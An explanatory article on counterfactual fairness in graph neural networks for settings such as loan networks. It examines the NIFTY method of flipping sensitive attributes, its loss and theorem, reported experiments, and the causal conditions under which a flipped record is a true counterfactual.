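# Counterfactual fairness by flipping sensitive attributes in graph data: assumptions and failures

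## What does it mean for a prediction made from a network of people to be counterfactually fair?

An automated prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had a sensitive attribute of theirs been different. A sensitive attribute is a recorded trait, such as race, sex or age group, that should not drive the decision. The idea comes from causal inference, and researchers first applied it to tables in which each row describes one person and no row affects another. They later applied it to graph neural networks (GNNs), which predict something about a person partly from the people they are linked to. Several of these methods flip the attribute, which means they change its value but keep every other feature and every link the same, and train the GNN to give the same output before and after. The data alone do not settle whether the flipped record describes what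 the person's data would have been, because that is a causal question.

### A loan network

A lender might have a graph of loan applicants in which each applicant is a node and a link joins two applicants with a social or financial connection, such as friendship or regular payments from one to the other. The features of applicant i (income, savings, existing debt) form a row xᵢ of a feature matrix X. The adjacency matrix A records the links, with Aᵢⱼ equal to 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The sensitive attribute s is 0 or 1 for each applicant and may or may not be a column of X. The label y is 1 for someone who repays. The lender knows y only for past borrowers and wants a prediction ŷ for everyone else.

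Credit agencies have begun to try such models. *DefaultGNN* (2026) describes a test with Techfin Ratings, a licensed credit rating agency, on a network of transactions between buyers and sellers. Adding the GNN's default scores to the agency's own model raised the share of sole proprietors who would pass a simulated approval threshold from 36.13% to 47.24%, while the default rate among those approved fell from 0.14% to 0.11%. Researchers also test fairness methods on graphs whose links can connect strangers. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses several datasets, including Credit, whose 30,000 nodes are credit card users linked by similar spending and repayment behaviour, whether or not they have met.

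A GNN computes a representation for each applicant, a vector of numbers z, by mixing the applicant's features with those of the neighbours. This mixing is message passing. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, write it in a general form: an aggregation function pools the neighbours' current vectors, and an update function combines the pool with the node's own vector. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed what is still a standard version, the graph convolutional network (GCN). For a single node, one of its layers is

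zᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( Σⱼ zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ / √(dᵢ dⱼ) )

The sum runs over i's neighbours and i itself, because the GCN gives every node a link to itself. dᵢ is the number of i's links, including the self-link. W⁽ˡ⁾ is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function, e.g. one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The starting vector zᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the feature row xᵢ. After one layer, i's vector also depends on its neighbours' features, and a second layer adds those of the neighbours' neighbours. A classifier then turns the final zᵢ into a probability of repayment, and the lender approves the loan if that probability is high enough.

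Suppose an applicant earns 34,000 a year and has three friends who earn 30,000, 32,000 and 52,000. If everyone has the same number of links, the weighted sum is a plain average. Before W and σ are applied, one layer averages the four incomes to 37,000. If a friend earning 28,000 replaces the one earning 52,000, her figure drops to 31,000, although her own record hasn't changed.

### Why links can carry bias

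A model that uses a table makes a prediction about an applicant from her own row, but a model that uses a network also draws on the circumstances of other people. People do not choose their connections at random. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two drawings of the same population. Most links stay within a group in one drawing but not in the other, and fairness measures designed for tables do not detect the difference.

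Homophily is the tendency of people who share an attribute to be linked. For a single node, h is the share of its neighbours who belong to its own group, so an applicant with four friends, three of them from her own group, has an h of 0.75. In a review of decades of evidence, *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) found the strongest divides along race and ethnicity, followed roughly by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. In one US national sample they cite, 8% of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would produce. Smith, McPherson and Smith-Lovin (2014), in *Social networks are more demographically diverse than in the past*, report that homophily by gender is declining while contact between age groups has become rarer. Among teenagers, gender can matter more than race. *Strong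 and weak tie homophily in adolescent friendship networks* finds that, across 153 friendship networks and after controls, same-gender ties were 3.75 times as likely as cross-gender ones, while same-race nominations were 1.14 times as likely as cross-race ones.

A high h doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for one's own group. If 90% of people belong to one group, its members would have an h of about 0.9 even if they chose their friends at random. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily and distinguish it from any homophily beyond what chance would produce. The distinction doesn't affect message passing, because the layer averages over whatever links exist.

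Deleting s from the features therefore does not remove it from the representation. Lu and colleagues explain that repeated averaging over same-group neighbourhoods lets z encode group membership even when X does not contain it. *BeMap* (2023) tested this directly by training a GCN and an ordinary neural network that ignores links, freezing the first layer of each, and trying to predict the sensitive attribute from that layer's output. The classifier put everyone in the majority group when it used the ordinary network's layer, but with the GCN's layer it was much more accurate for nodes whose neighbours were likely to belong to the minority.

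However, message passing does not always increase bias. Averaging pulls the two groups' mean features together, but it also reduces the variation within each group, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. *FMP* (2022) gives a sufficient condition for message passing to strengthen the dependence between features and s overall: f² × d > 1, where f is the factor that multiplies the distance between group means, and d is the smaller of the two groups' connection degrees (roughly, links per person). If both groups have the same h, counting each person as one of their own neighbours, then f = 2h − 1. At h = 0.9, f is 0.8 and a connection degree of 2 is enough (0.64 × 2 = 1.28). At h = 0.6, f is 0.2 and the degree has to exceed 25. A graph that doesn't meet this condition may still amplify bias.

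### Gaps between groups

The usual measures of unfairness compare groups. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of positive predictions:

ΔSP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose true label is positive, here those who would repay:

ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

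Suppose each group has 100 applicants. In group 0, 50 would repay, and the lender approves 40 applicants, including 35 of those 50. In group 1, 75 would repay, and the lender approves 64 applicants, including 60 of those 75. The approval rates are 0.40 and 0.64, so ΔSP is 0.24. Among applicants who would repay, the rates are 35/50 = 0.70 and 60/75 = 0.80, so ΔEO is 0.10. Much of ΔSP reflects the groups' different repayment rates, which ΔEO partly excludes.

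A model that approves every applicant gets a perfect score of zero on both measures, as *FairGSE* (2025) points out, because its approval rate is 1 in each group and in every subset of each group. The measures also compare averages, which can hide unfair decisions about individuals. A lender could reject some members of group 0 because of their group, approve an equal number of other members for the same reason, and leave the group's approval rate unchanged. Determining whether an applicant's group affected their own loan decision requires a different kind of definition.

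### Computing a counterfactual

That definition needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each determine one variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors, or noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter set the flame, and the flame determines how thoroughly the meat cooks. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with "flame = low". The meat then comes out rare, but the knob stays where it was, because changes pass only from causes to effects.

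An invented model for the loan applicants, in thousands, might be

income = 30 + 10·s + u₁

savings = 0.5·income + u₂

The 10 stands for whatever causes members of group 1 to earn more in this economy. The noise terms u₁ and u₂ stand for everything else about a person that affects earning and saving, and they do not depend on s.

An applicant in group 0 has an income of 34 and savings of 20. Computing what her record would have been in group 1 takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers her noise from her record: u₁ = 34 − 30 = 4 and u₂ = 20 − 17 = 3. Action changes her group to 1. Prediction recomputes everything downstream with the same noise, so her income becomes 30 + 10 + 4 = 44 and her savings become 22 + 3 = 25. The equations in this example determine the noise exactly. Often they do not, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over the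 possible noise values, given the record.

### The definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built their criterion on this computation. Write U for the background factors and Ŷₛ′(U) for the prediction that results when the attribute is set to s′ and U stays as it is. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute s,

P( Ŷₛ(U) = y | X = x, S = s ) = P( Ŷₛ′(U) = y | X = x, S = s )

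for every outcome y and every value s′ that the attribute can take. Both sides condition on the same actual person. Only the attribute under which the model computes the prediction differs, along with whatever follows from it. In words: the prediction has the same distribution for the person as for that person's counterfactual.

A rule that approves anyone with an income of at least 40 is not counterfactually fair to the applicant above, even though it doesn't use s, because it rejects her at 34 and would have approved her at 44. A rule based on u₁ and u₂ is fair to her, because these are 4 and 3 in both worlds. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of variables that are not downstream of the attribute is counterfactually fair. Computing u₁ from income requires knowing s, so a fair predictor may have to use the attribute one might have wanted to delete. They give the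 example of a car insurer. One racial group prefers red cars but drives no more aggressively than anyone else, while aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red. Pricing by colour alone therefore penalises the group. In a linear model, aggressiveness can be recovered from colour and race together, so pricing by both is fair.

Two people whose records match except for their group are not each other's counterfactuals. Someone in group 1 with an income of 34 has a u₁ of −6, while the applicant's is 4, so a fair rule based on u₁ may well treat them differently.

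Meeting the criterion can reduce accuracy. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 US law students. Their typical error (root mean squared) was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.929 when they predicted from an inferred "knowledge" variable that race and sex do not affect. When they generated counterfactual students of another race, the predictions of the model without race and sex still shifted, though less than those of the full model. They generated these students from a causal model that they assumed to be true, so the reliability of this check depends on the accuracy of that model. They acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not identify the right one.

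The criterion also rules out some accurate predictions. If prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work, and people without work default more often, then group membership is a cause of default. Even a perfect forecast of who will default then violates counterfactual fairness. A lender may object that it did not create the prejudice and will bear the losses, but Kusner and colleagues say the definition is meant to remove such inherited bias. Another objection is that nobody can intervene on a person's race, so the counterfactual has no clear meaning. Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, some of which people have made in practice, for example by randomising the names on job applications.

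On a graph, the applicant's prediction depends on A, her own features and her neighbours' features, and s may causally affect any of these. Had she belonged to group 1, she might have had different friends, in which case a full counterfactual would change her links as well as raise her income.

A shortcut is to change the sensitive attribute and recompute nothing else, which requires no causal model. NIFTY, a training method from 2021, relies on this shortcut. Whether the result is a true counterfactual depends on what the attribute causes. In *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) consider a 27-year-old man with an income of 65,000 and a 60% chance of a loan, and ask whether his chance would be the same had he been a woman. They argue that replacing "male" with "female" in his record does not answer the question, because gender affects job opportunities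 and, as a woman, he would probably have had a different income. For the applicant in group 0, the shortcut produces a member of group 1 with an income of 34 and savings of 20, whereas the causal model gives 44 and 25.

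## How does training on flipped attributes work?

NIFTY (short for "unifying fairness and stability") trains a GNN to give each person the same representation before and after their sensitive attribute is flipped. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) presents it as an addition to existing GNNs. A stable model gives nearly the same output when small random errors enter its input. A flip is also a small change to the input, so the same kind of training might make a model insensitive to both.

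Agarwal and colleagues call an encoder (the part of the network that computes representations) counterfactually fair if, for every node i,

ENC(i) = ENC(i with s flipped)

while everything else stays constant. This is flip invariance, applied to the representation.

### The altered copies

Each round of training makes altered copies of the original graph. One of these, the flipped view, changes only the sensitive attribute s, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The definition above flips s for one node, but later work that builds on NIFTY describes flipping it for every node at once.

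The noisy view leaves s alone and disturbs the rest. Each non-sensitive feature has a probability of 0.1 of receiving a random error:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + r ∘ δ

Here r is a row of zeros and ones that picks out the features to disturb, δ is a row of random numbers from a normal distribution, and ∘ multiplies them entry by entry. Each link also has a 0.001 probability of being removed, so the smallest graph that Agarwal and colleagues used loses about 22 of its 22,242 links.

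The method works only if s is one of the features. Franco, D'Amato and colleagues (2024), in *Fair graph representation learning*, note that NIFTY needs s both for training and for prediction, and that some laws forbid such use. A lender that deleted the column would have a flip-invariant model without this training, because there would be nothing to flip. The model could still infer the group from income or friends, so flip invariance concerns only the direct use of the recorded attribute.

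### Matching the representations

One encoder processes the original graph and the altered copies with the same weights, a setup called a Siamese network. It produces a vector zᵢ from the original graph and a vector z̃ᵢ from an altered copy, and training is meant to make the two vectors similar.

The obvious loss would be the distance between zᵢ and z̃ᵢ. An encoder could reduce that distance to zero by giving every applicant the same vector, which would be useless for prediction. NIFTY uses two devices that researchers had developed for Siamese networks to discourage this. The first is a predictor t, a single layer of weights that transforms one vector before the comparison with the other. The second is the stop-gradient, written sg, which treats a vector as a fixed target. When the training algorithm works out how to change the weights, it adjusts only the side of the comparison that went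 through t. The loss uses each vector once as the target:

L_sim = average over i of ½ [ D( t(zᵢ), sg(z̃ᵢ) ) + D( t(z̃ᵢ), sg(zᵢ) ) ]

D is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine for (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, so the distance is 0.04. The distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is zero because the vectors point in the same direction and cosine distance doesn't depend on length.

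The encoder also has to be useful for the actual task. A second loss, the binary cross-entropy L_class, penalises the classifier f for giving a low probability to the true outcome. The total loss is

(1 − λ) · L_class + λ · L_sim

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of invariance against accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used 0.6. If a borrower who repaid had received a probability of 0.8, her cross-entropy would be −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. With a similarity loss of 0.04, she would contribute 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.04 ≈ 0.11 to the total. L_sim needs no labels, and Franco and colleagues write it as an average over labelled and unlabelled nodes alike.

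The similarity loss L_sim can be zero even when flipping the sensitive attribute changes z. Suppose the second entry of z is −1 for group 0 and 1 for group 1, so that a flip turns (a, −1) into (a, 1). A predictor t that reverses the sign of the second entry maps each vector onto the other, so L_sim is zero although z still encodes the applicant's group. Comparing the original with a noisy but unflipped copy would penalise this predictor, because t would have to leave z roughly unchanged.

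It is unclear whether NIFTY makes that comparison. Its published algorithm encodes three versions of each node (original, noisy and flipped), but the loss formula compares only two. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) released code with example commands that set separate noise rates for two views. This suggests that in practice the training compares two noisy copies, one of them flipped.

### Normalising the weights

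NIFTY also changes the network itself. Agarwal and colleagues write a GNN layer with separate weights for a node's own vector and for its neighbours' vectors:

zᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( W_a zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + W_n Σⱼ zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ )

where the sum runs over i's neighbours. They divide W_a by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. A matrix that multiplies one entry by 3 and another by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3. After the division it multiplies them by 1 and about 0.17, so no change in the node's own vector can grow as it passes through W_a. W_n stays as it is.

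The whole procedure, with all three versions of the graph, looks like this:

```
repeat for 1,000 rounds:
    divide W_a in every layer by its spectral norm
    X_flip  = X with s replaced by 1 - s
    X_noise = X with random errors in about 10% of non-sensitive entries
    A_noise = A without about 0.1% of its links
    Z       = ENC(A, X)
    Z_flip  = ENC(A, X_flip)
    Z_noise = ENC(A_noise, X_noise)
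    L_sim   = mismatch of Z with Z_flip and Z_noise, using t and sg
    L_class = cross-entropy of f(Z) on the labelled nodes
    adjust ENC, t and f to reduce (1 - λ)·L_class + λ·L_sim
```

Once training ends, the lender discards t and the altered copies and uses f(ENC(A, X)).

### What the fairness theorem guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues support the normalisation with a theorem, their Theorem 2. It bounds how far a flip can move a representation:

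‖ ENC(i with s flipped) − ENC(i) ‖ ≤ ‖W_a⁽¹⁾‖ × ‖W_a⁽²⁾‖ × … × ‖W_a⁽ᴷ⁾‖

for a network of K layers. The argument follows the change through the network. Flipping a binary attribute changes the input by exactly 1. Each layer can multiply the change by at most the norm of W_a, and common nonlinear functions such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero do not enlarge it.

After normalisation every factor on the right is 1, so the bound is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that a flip moves the representation by at most 1, whereas the definition of fairness requires it not to move at all. An encoder that returned s alone as the representation would satisfy the bound. If f is a logistic classifier whose weight vector has length 2, a move of 1 can raise its score from −1 to 1, which raises the predicted probability of repayment from 0.27 to 0.73 and could turn a rejection into an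 approval.

The proof also has a gap. The difference between the two representations contains a term for the neighbours, which Agarwal and colleagues drop because NIFTY removes very few links. Removing so few links leaves the list of neighbours almost unchanged, but the neighbours' vectors can still change. The first layer uses the applicant's new attribute value to compute her friends' vectors, and the second layer uses those vectors to compute hers.

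The bound fails in a small example. Suppose s is the only feature, each vector is a single number, both weights equal 1, and the applicant has three friends. Her s changes from 0 to 1. After one layer, her number and each friend's number have risen by 1. After two layers, hers has risen by 4, with 1 coming through her own number and 3 through her friends', although the theorem allows a rise of at most 1. More generally, with d friends, an own weight of a and a neighbour weight of n, the rise after two layers is a² + d·n². Normalisation fixes a at 1, but d·n² can still grow with the number of friends.

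Agarwal and colleagues used single-layer encoders in their experiments, so the effect of flipping one person's attribute could not pass through her neighbours and return to her. But if everyone's attribute changes at once, the neighbours' changes affect her result even in the first layer. When the applicant and her three friends all move from group 0 to group 1, her number rises by 4 after one layer.

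Later work also bounds the weights. *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (Chen et al.) derives a tight bound for a different family of fair GNNs, which are trained against an adversary that is itself trained to predict the sensitive attribute. The bound is enforced during training to keep the training stable.

The theorem for NIFTY gives a reason to expect smaller changes when the sensitive attribute is flipped, but experiments are needed to measure how many decisions change.

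### How many predictions still change

Agarwal and colleagues measured this with an unfairness score, the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changes when the sensitive attribute is flipped. They used three graphs that link people with similar records. German credit has 1,000 bank clients, whom the model classifies as good or bad credit risks, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Recidivism has 18,876 defendants released on bail in US state courts. The model predicts the likelihood of a violent crime, and the sensitive attribute is race. Credit has card users, for whom the model predicts default, and the sensitive attribute is age.

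They added NIFTY to five GNNs (GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE, Infomax and JK). The table gives averages over five runs, first without NIFTY and then with it. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positive cases that it finds.

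| Graph | GNN | Unfairness score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 21.36 → 1.12 | 74.00 → 70.32 | 80.05 → 81.98 |
| German | GIN | 8.40 → 0.08 | 72.69 → 69.46 | 82.62 → 82.77 |
| German | GraphSAGE | 8.40 → 0.00 | 74.54 → 70.54 | 81.15 → 78.14 |
| German | Infomax | 16.16 → 1.04 | 67.98 → 72.01 | 72.70 → 81.98 |
| German | JK | 9.12 → 0.08 | 71.49 → 70.42 | 80.88 → 81.25 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 9.02 → 0.84 | 86.52 → 81.40 | 77.50 → 69.24 |
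| Recidivism | GIN | 12.40 → 1.09 | 81.32 → 84.28 | 70.97 → 72.07 |
| Recidivism | GraphSAGE | 6.39 → 0.46 | 91.29 → 92.43 | 81.58 → 82.08 |
| Recidivism | Infomax | 6.34 → 0.56 | 89.24 → 79.67 | 80.11 → 67.77 |
| Recidivism | JK | 4.20 → 0.64 | 88.60 → 81.73 | 79.61 → 70.20 |
| Credit | GCN | 2.04 → 0.63 | 72.97 → 71.92 | 82.02 → 81.99 |
| Credit | GIN | 14.89 → 0.59 | 73.71 → 71.28 | 82.04 → 84.97 |
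| Credit | GraphSAGE | 12.04 → 0.35 | 75.19 → 73.27 | 82.78 → 83.64 |
| Credit | Infomax | 4.87 → 0.09 | 74.17 → 71.86 | 82.58 → 81.70 |
| Credit | JK | 6.03 → 0.02 | 73.80 → 72.07 | 82.70 → 81.78 |

The unfairness score falls in all fifteen comparisons, usually by more than 90%. With the GCN on German credit, the number of test clients whose label depends on their recorded gender drops from about 53 to about 3 out of 250. The gaps between groups, which NIFTY does not target directly, also shrink in most cases.

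Agarwal and colleagues write that NIFTY does this without sacrificing predictive performance, but in the table AUROC falls in twelve of the fifteen cases, and by 2.3 points on average over all fifteen. On Recidivism, the GCN loses 5 points of AUROC and 8 of F1, and Infomax loses almost 10 points of AUROC and more than 12 of F1.

The steady F1 on German credit may not mean that the model still tells good risks from bad ones. About 70% of the clients in that dataset are good risks, so a model that called everyone a good risk would have an F1 of 82.35 and an unfairness score of zero. The example run published with NIFTY's code, for the GCN on this graph, has the same two scores, and none of its predictions change under noise. A model that approves nearly everyone would produce the same pattern. This can't explain all the averages in the table, because the GCN's approval rates still differ between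 men and women by 15 points.

In *FairGNN-Bagging*, Obando Valdivia, Barros and colleagues trained the GCN again on all three graphs, with and without NIFTY, ten times each. NIFTY again reduced the unfairness score, from 3.88 to 0.96 on German credit, from 5.08 to 0.88 on Recidivism and from 5.58 to 0.75 on Credit. The scores with NIFTY are close to the original ones, but the ordinary GCN's score on German credit is less than a fifth of the original 21.36, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. NIFTY also reduced predictive performance on Recidivism more than before, with AUROC falling from 93.65 to 85.93 and F1 from 83.44 to 64.92.

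### Which part of NIFTY does the work

To separate the new loss from the weight normalisation, Agarwal and colleagues removed each in turn from the GCN on Recidivism.

| Version | Unfairness score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 9.02 | 86.52 | 77.50 |
| Normalisation only | 2.61 | 80.02 | 67.51 |
| New loss only | 1.64 | 84.83 | 76.15 |
| Both | 0.84 | 81.40 | 69.24 |

The new loss alone removes 82% of the label changes and lowers each accuracy measure by less than 2 points. Normalisation alone removes 71% and lowers AUROC by 6.5 points and F1 by 10. Using both lowers the unfairness score from 1.64 with the loss alone to 0.84, but the 1.64 has a standard deviation of 1.58 across runs, so the gain is uncertain. Most of the lost accuracy on this graph seems to come from normalisation. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 90.7% improvement as evidence for their theory of normalisation,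 but that figure is for both components together.

The ablation has no version that keeps the noise and drops the flipped view, or the reverse, so the contribution of the flip itself is unknown and may be modest. Agarwal and colleagues also tested RobustGCN, a method for resisting deliberate tampering with the graph that involves no flipping. Its unfairness scores were 7.68 on German credit and 2.61 on Recidivism, against 21.36 and 9.02 for the ordinary GCN. On Recidivism its AUROC was 87.25, slightly above the ordinary GCN's. These results fit the idea that stability and flip invariance go together, and they also mean that a low score doesn't prove that training on flipped records was necessary.

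Agarwal and colleagues also varied λ. With GIN on German credit, a λ of 0.1 reduced the unfairness score by 94.29%. They found near-perfect invariance with little loss of accuracy for λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and accuracy declined as λ rose further. Their main experiments use 0.6, just outside that range, so a smaller λ might have avoided some of the losses in the table.

### Attributes with more than two values

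NIFTY's flip assumes a binary attribute, and Franco and colleagues likewise leave larger numbers of groups aside. The loss extends easily, though. If s has K possible values, each person has K − 1 alternatives. Write zᵢᵏ for i's representation when the attribute is set to k. The averaged loss is

L_sim = average over i of 1/(K − 1) · Σ ½ [ D( t(zᵢ), sg(zᵢᵏ) ) + D( t(zᵢᵏ), sg(zᵢ) ) ]

where the sum runs over every value k other than i's own. With K = 2 it has a single term and becomes NIFTY's loss.

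One way to build the copies for everyone at once is to arrange the values in a circle. With five age bands, the first copy moves each person up one band (with the top band wrapping around to the bottom), the second moves each person up two, and so on. After four copies, everyone has had each of the other four bands exactly once.

Each copy requires another pass through the encoder. For an attribute with K values, the K − 1 copies plus the original and noisy graphs require K + 1 passes per round, so an attribute with five values needs six passes, compared with three for a binary attribute. Picking one of the K − 1 copies at random in each round requires less computation and gives the same loss on average, but the loss fluctuates more.

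Averaging can also make one large distance look small. If moving to one band produces a distance of 0.4 and moving to the other three produces none, the average is 0.1, the same as if all four distances were 0.1. Training on the largest distance would avoid this. The same choice arises when measuring gaps between groups. Dong and colleagues describe two extensions of statistical parity, one using the variance of the groups' approval rates and the other using the largest difference between any two groups. The strict version of the unfairness score would count a person if any of the K − 1 flips changes the label.

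The bound in Theorem 2 would loosen slightly if the attribute were stored as a row of zeros with a single 1, which is how models usually store categories. Changing the category moves the 1, which changes two entries. The input then changes by √2, or about 1.41, and the bound rises by the same factor.

The simpler alternative is to merge values until two remain. Agarwal and colleagues did this with age on the Credit graph, grouping people into those 25 or younger and those older than 25. This puts people aged 26 and 70 in the same group, so flipping age never compares them. A model could treat borrowers of 30 and 60 very differently, for instance through spending habits that vary with age, and still have an unfairness score of zero. The cut also separates people aged 25 and 26, whose circumstances are probably similar. Narrower bands would expose more differences in treatment, but they would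 require more computation and leave fewer people in each band.

Age could also remain a number. Each training round would then draw a random alternative age for each person. Dong and colleagues describe a measure of group gaps for continuous attributes such as age, called generalised demographic parity. It takes the average prediction at each age, measures its distance from the overall average, and averages these distances over the population.

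### Other methods built on the flip

Franco and colleagues kept NIFTY's flip and loss and added two steps. The first, biased edge dropout, takes group membership into account when removing links. After NIFTY has removed links at random, the method checks what share of the remaining links join members of the same group. If the share exceeds a chosen limit, it swaps some of these same-group links for cross-group links that NIFTY had removed, until the graph meets the limit or no removed cross-group links are left. The second is a small network that rewrites everyone's features before training. It learns to keep the new features close to the originals while bringing the two groups' average internal representations together.

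Obando Valdivia and colleagues trained 10 or 20 NIFTY models on different disturbed versions of the graph, each missing about 30% of its links, and took a vote of their predictions for each label. With 20 models and a simple majority, the unfairness score fell from 0.96 to zero on German credit and from 0.75 to 0.06 on Credit. On Recidivism, the score rose from 0.88 to 2.14, while AUROC recovered from 85.93 to 88.91. They also tested biased edge dropout in single NIFTY models. The score changed little on two graphs but rose from 0.96 to 1.82 on German credit, which is perhaps unsurprising because the technique is meant to reduce gaps between groups.

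Some similar-looking methods do not flip the sensitive attribute, s. Guo and colleagues list *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (Köse and Shen, 2021) alongside NIFTY as an approach to counterfactual fairness on graphs. Its method hides features, with a higher probability the more clearly they correlate with s, and deletes links according to the groups they join. One of its schemes has "counterfactual" in its name but leaves each person's own attribute unchanged. It computes one representation of the person mainly from neighbours in the same group and another mainly from neighbours in the other group, and trains the network to make the two agree.

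*Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) also pairs factual with counterfactual inputs, but its model generates graphs by removing noise step by step. The method is meant to produce links that do not depend on the sensitive attribute, and it assumes that the features are already independent of that attribute.

Recent work on classification tends to use NIFTY as a baseline. In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, Wo, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the plain flip "generally ineffective" and replace it with a search for similar people in the other group. Their experiments, on the Slovak social network Pokec, compare this approach with NIFTY as a whole and do not test the flip on its own. The results they list for link removal as a general strategy are identical to those for NIFTY.

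## When is a flipped record a true counterfactual?

A flipped record shows what a person's data would have been with a different sensitive attribute only if that attribute doesn't affect their other features or links. In *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) criticize flip-based methods for implicitly assuming this, since race, for example, can influence both where people live and whom they know.

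### The condition

A causal model of the loan network needs one equation for features and one for links. Let xᵢ stand for applicant i's features other than s:

xᵢ = F(sᵢ, uᵢ)

Aᵢⱼ = G(sᵢ, sⱼ, vᵢⱼ)

The noise uᵢ covers everything else that shapes the applicant's features, and vᵢⱼ covers everything else that decides whether i and j form a link. A more complete model would also let features affect links, since people often befriend colleagues with similar pay.

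The counterfactual record of an applicant with attribute s is the record she would have had if her attribute were s′, with her noise and other people's attributes unchanged.

| Record | Attribute | Features | Link to person j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | s | F(s, u) | G(s, sⱼ, v) |
| Flipped | s′ | F(s, u) | G(s, sⱼ, v) |
| Counterfactual | s′ | F(s′, u) | G(s′, sⱼ, v) |

The last two rows match exactly when F(s′, u) = F(s, u) and G(s′, sⱼ, v) = G(s, sⱼ, v) for every j. These equalities can hold by chance for one person, but for the flip to be right for everyone, whatever their noise, neither F nor G can depend on the person's own attribute. The attribute may still affect whether the person repays, because repayment is not part of the record given to the model.

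A flipped record can fail to be a true counterfactual even when the groups have equal averages. Suppose a feature equals 10 + u in group 0 and 10 − u in group 1, where u is symmetric around zero. The feature has the same distribution in both groups, so no classifier could guess the group from it. But a person with u = 3 would have a value of 13 in group 0 and 7 in group 1, and flipping only her group label leaves the value unchanged.

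The same reasoning applies to links. Imagine that an applicant in group 0 could befriend 20 people, ten from each group. Each vᵢⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a friendship forms if it falls below 0.3 for two people in the same group or below 0.1 for two people in different groups. She has three friends in group 0 and one in group 1. Had she belonged to group 1:

- Each friend in group 0 has a v somewhere below 0.3, and the friendship would survive only if it is below 0.1. She would keep one of the three on average.
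- Her friend in group 1 has a v below 0.1 and would certainly remain.
- Each of the nine other members of group 1 has a v above 0.1 and would become a friend if it is below 0.3, which has a probability of 2/9. She would gain two on average.

The seven other members of group 0 would remain strangers. On average she would again have four friends, three of them now in group 1, so three quarters of her friends would still share her group. The flip moves her to group 1 but leaves her with three friends from group 0, which is unusual for a member of group 1. These numbers also depend on how the noise enters. If each pair had separate, unrelated random numbers for the same-group and cross-group cases, each of her friendships in group 0 would survive with a probability of only 0.1. Both versions predict the same friendship rates, so we could not use data on who knows whom to tell them apart.

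The condition is easiest to defend when someone acquires the attribute after everything else in the record. A disability caused by an accident last week cannot have affected last year's income or friendships formed at school. The condition is hardest to defend for age. If a lender records the length of each client's credit history, flipping a 60-year-old to "25 or younger" can produce a record of a young client with a 30-year credit history.

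### Two predictors that get opposite results

A model with one feature shows how far the flip and the counterfactual can diverge. Let

x = 2s + u

and take a person with s = 1 and x = 5. Her noise is u = 5 − 2 = 3, so in group 0 she would have had x = 3. The flip gives her s = 0 and leaves x at 5. Now compare a predictor that returns x with one that returns x − 2s.

| Predictor | Actual (s = 1, x = 5) | Flipped (s = 0, x = 5) | Counterfactual (s = 0, x = 3) |
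|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| x − 2s | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Flip invariance is neither sufficient nor necessary for counterfactual fairness. The predictor x passes the flip test but is counterfactually unfair. If a lender approves scores of at least 4, this person gets a loan that she would not have got in group 0. The predictor x − 2s always equals u, so it is counterfactually fair even though it fails the flip test. Under NIFTY's unfairness score, this person would count as treated unfairly, because flipping s changes her label from reject to approve.

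The conflict extends to other predictors in this example. When a person moves from group 0 to group 1, the output of any linear predictor a·x + b·s changes by b under the flip and by 2a + b under the causal model. Flip invariance requires b = 0 and counterfactual fairness requires b = −2a, so both hold only if a and b are zero, which makes the predictor constant. A nonlinear predictor that passes the flip test is a function of x alone, so to be counterfactually fair it must also give the same output at u and u + 2 for every u. This rules out any predictor that increases with x. Training with NIFTY's similarity loss would penalise x − 2s and push the model towards x.

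A real dataset would usually contain other features that s does not affect, and a model could satisfy both requirements by relying on those. But the flip does not make the model rely on them, because it treats all features alike.

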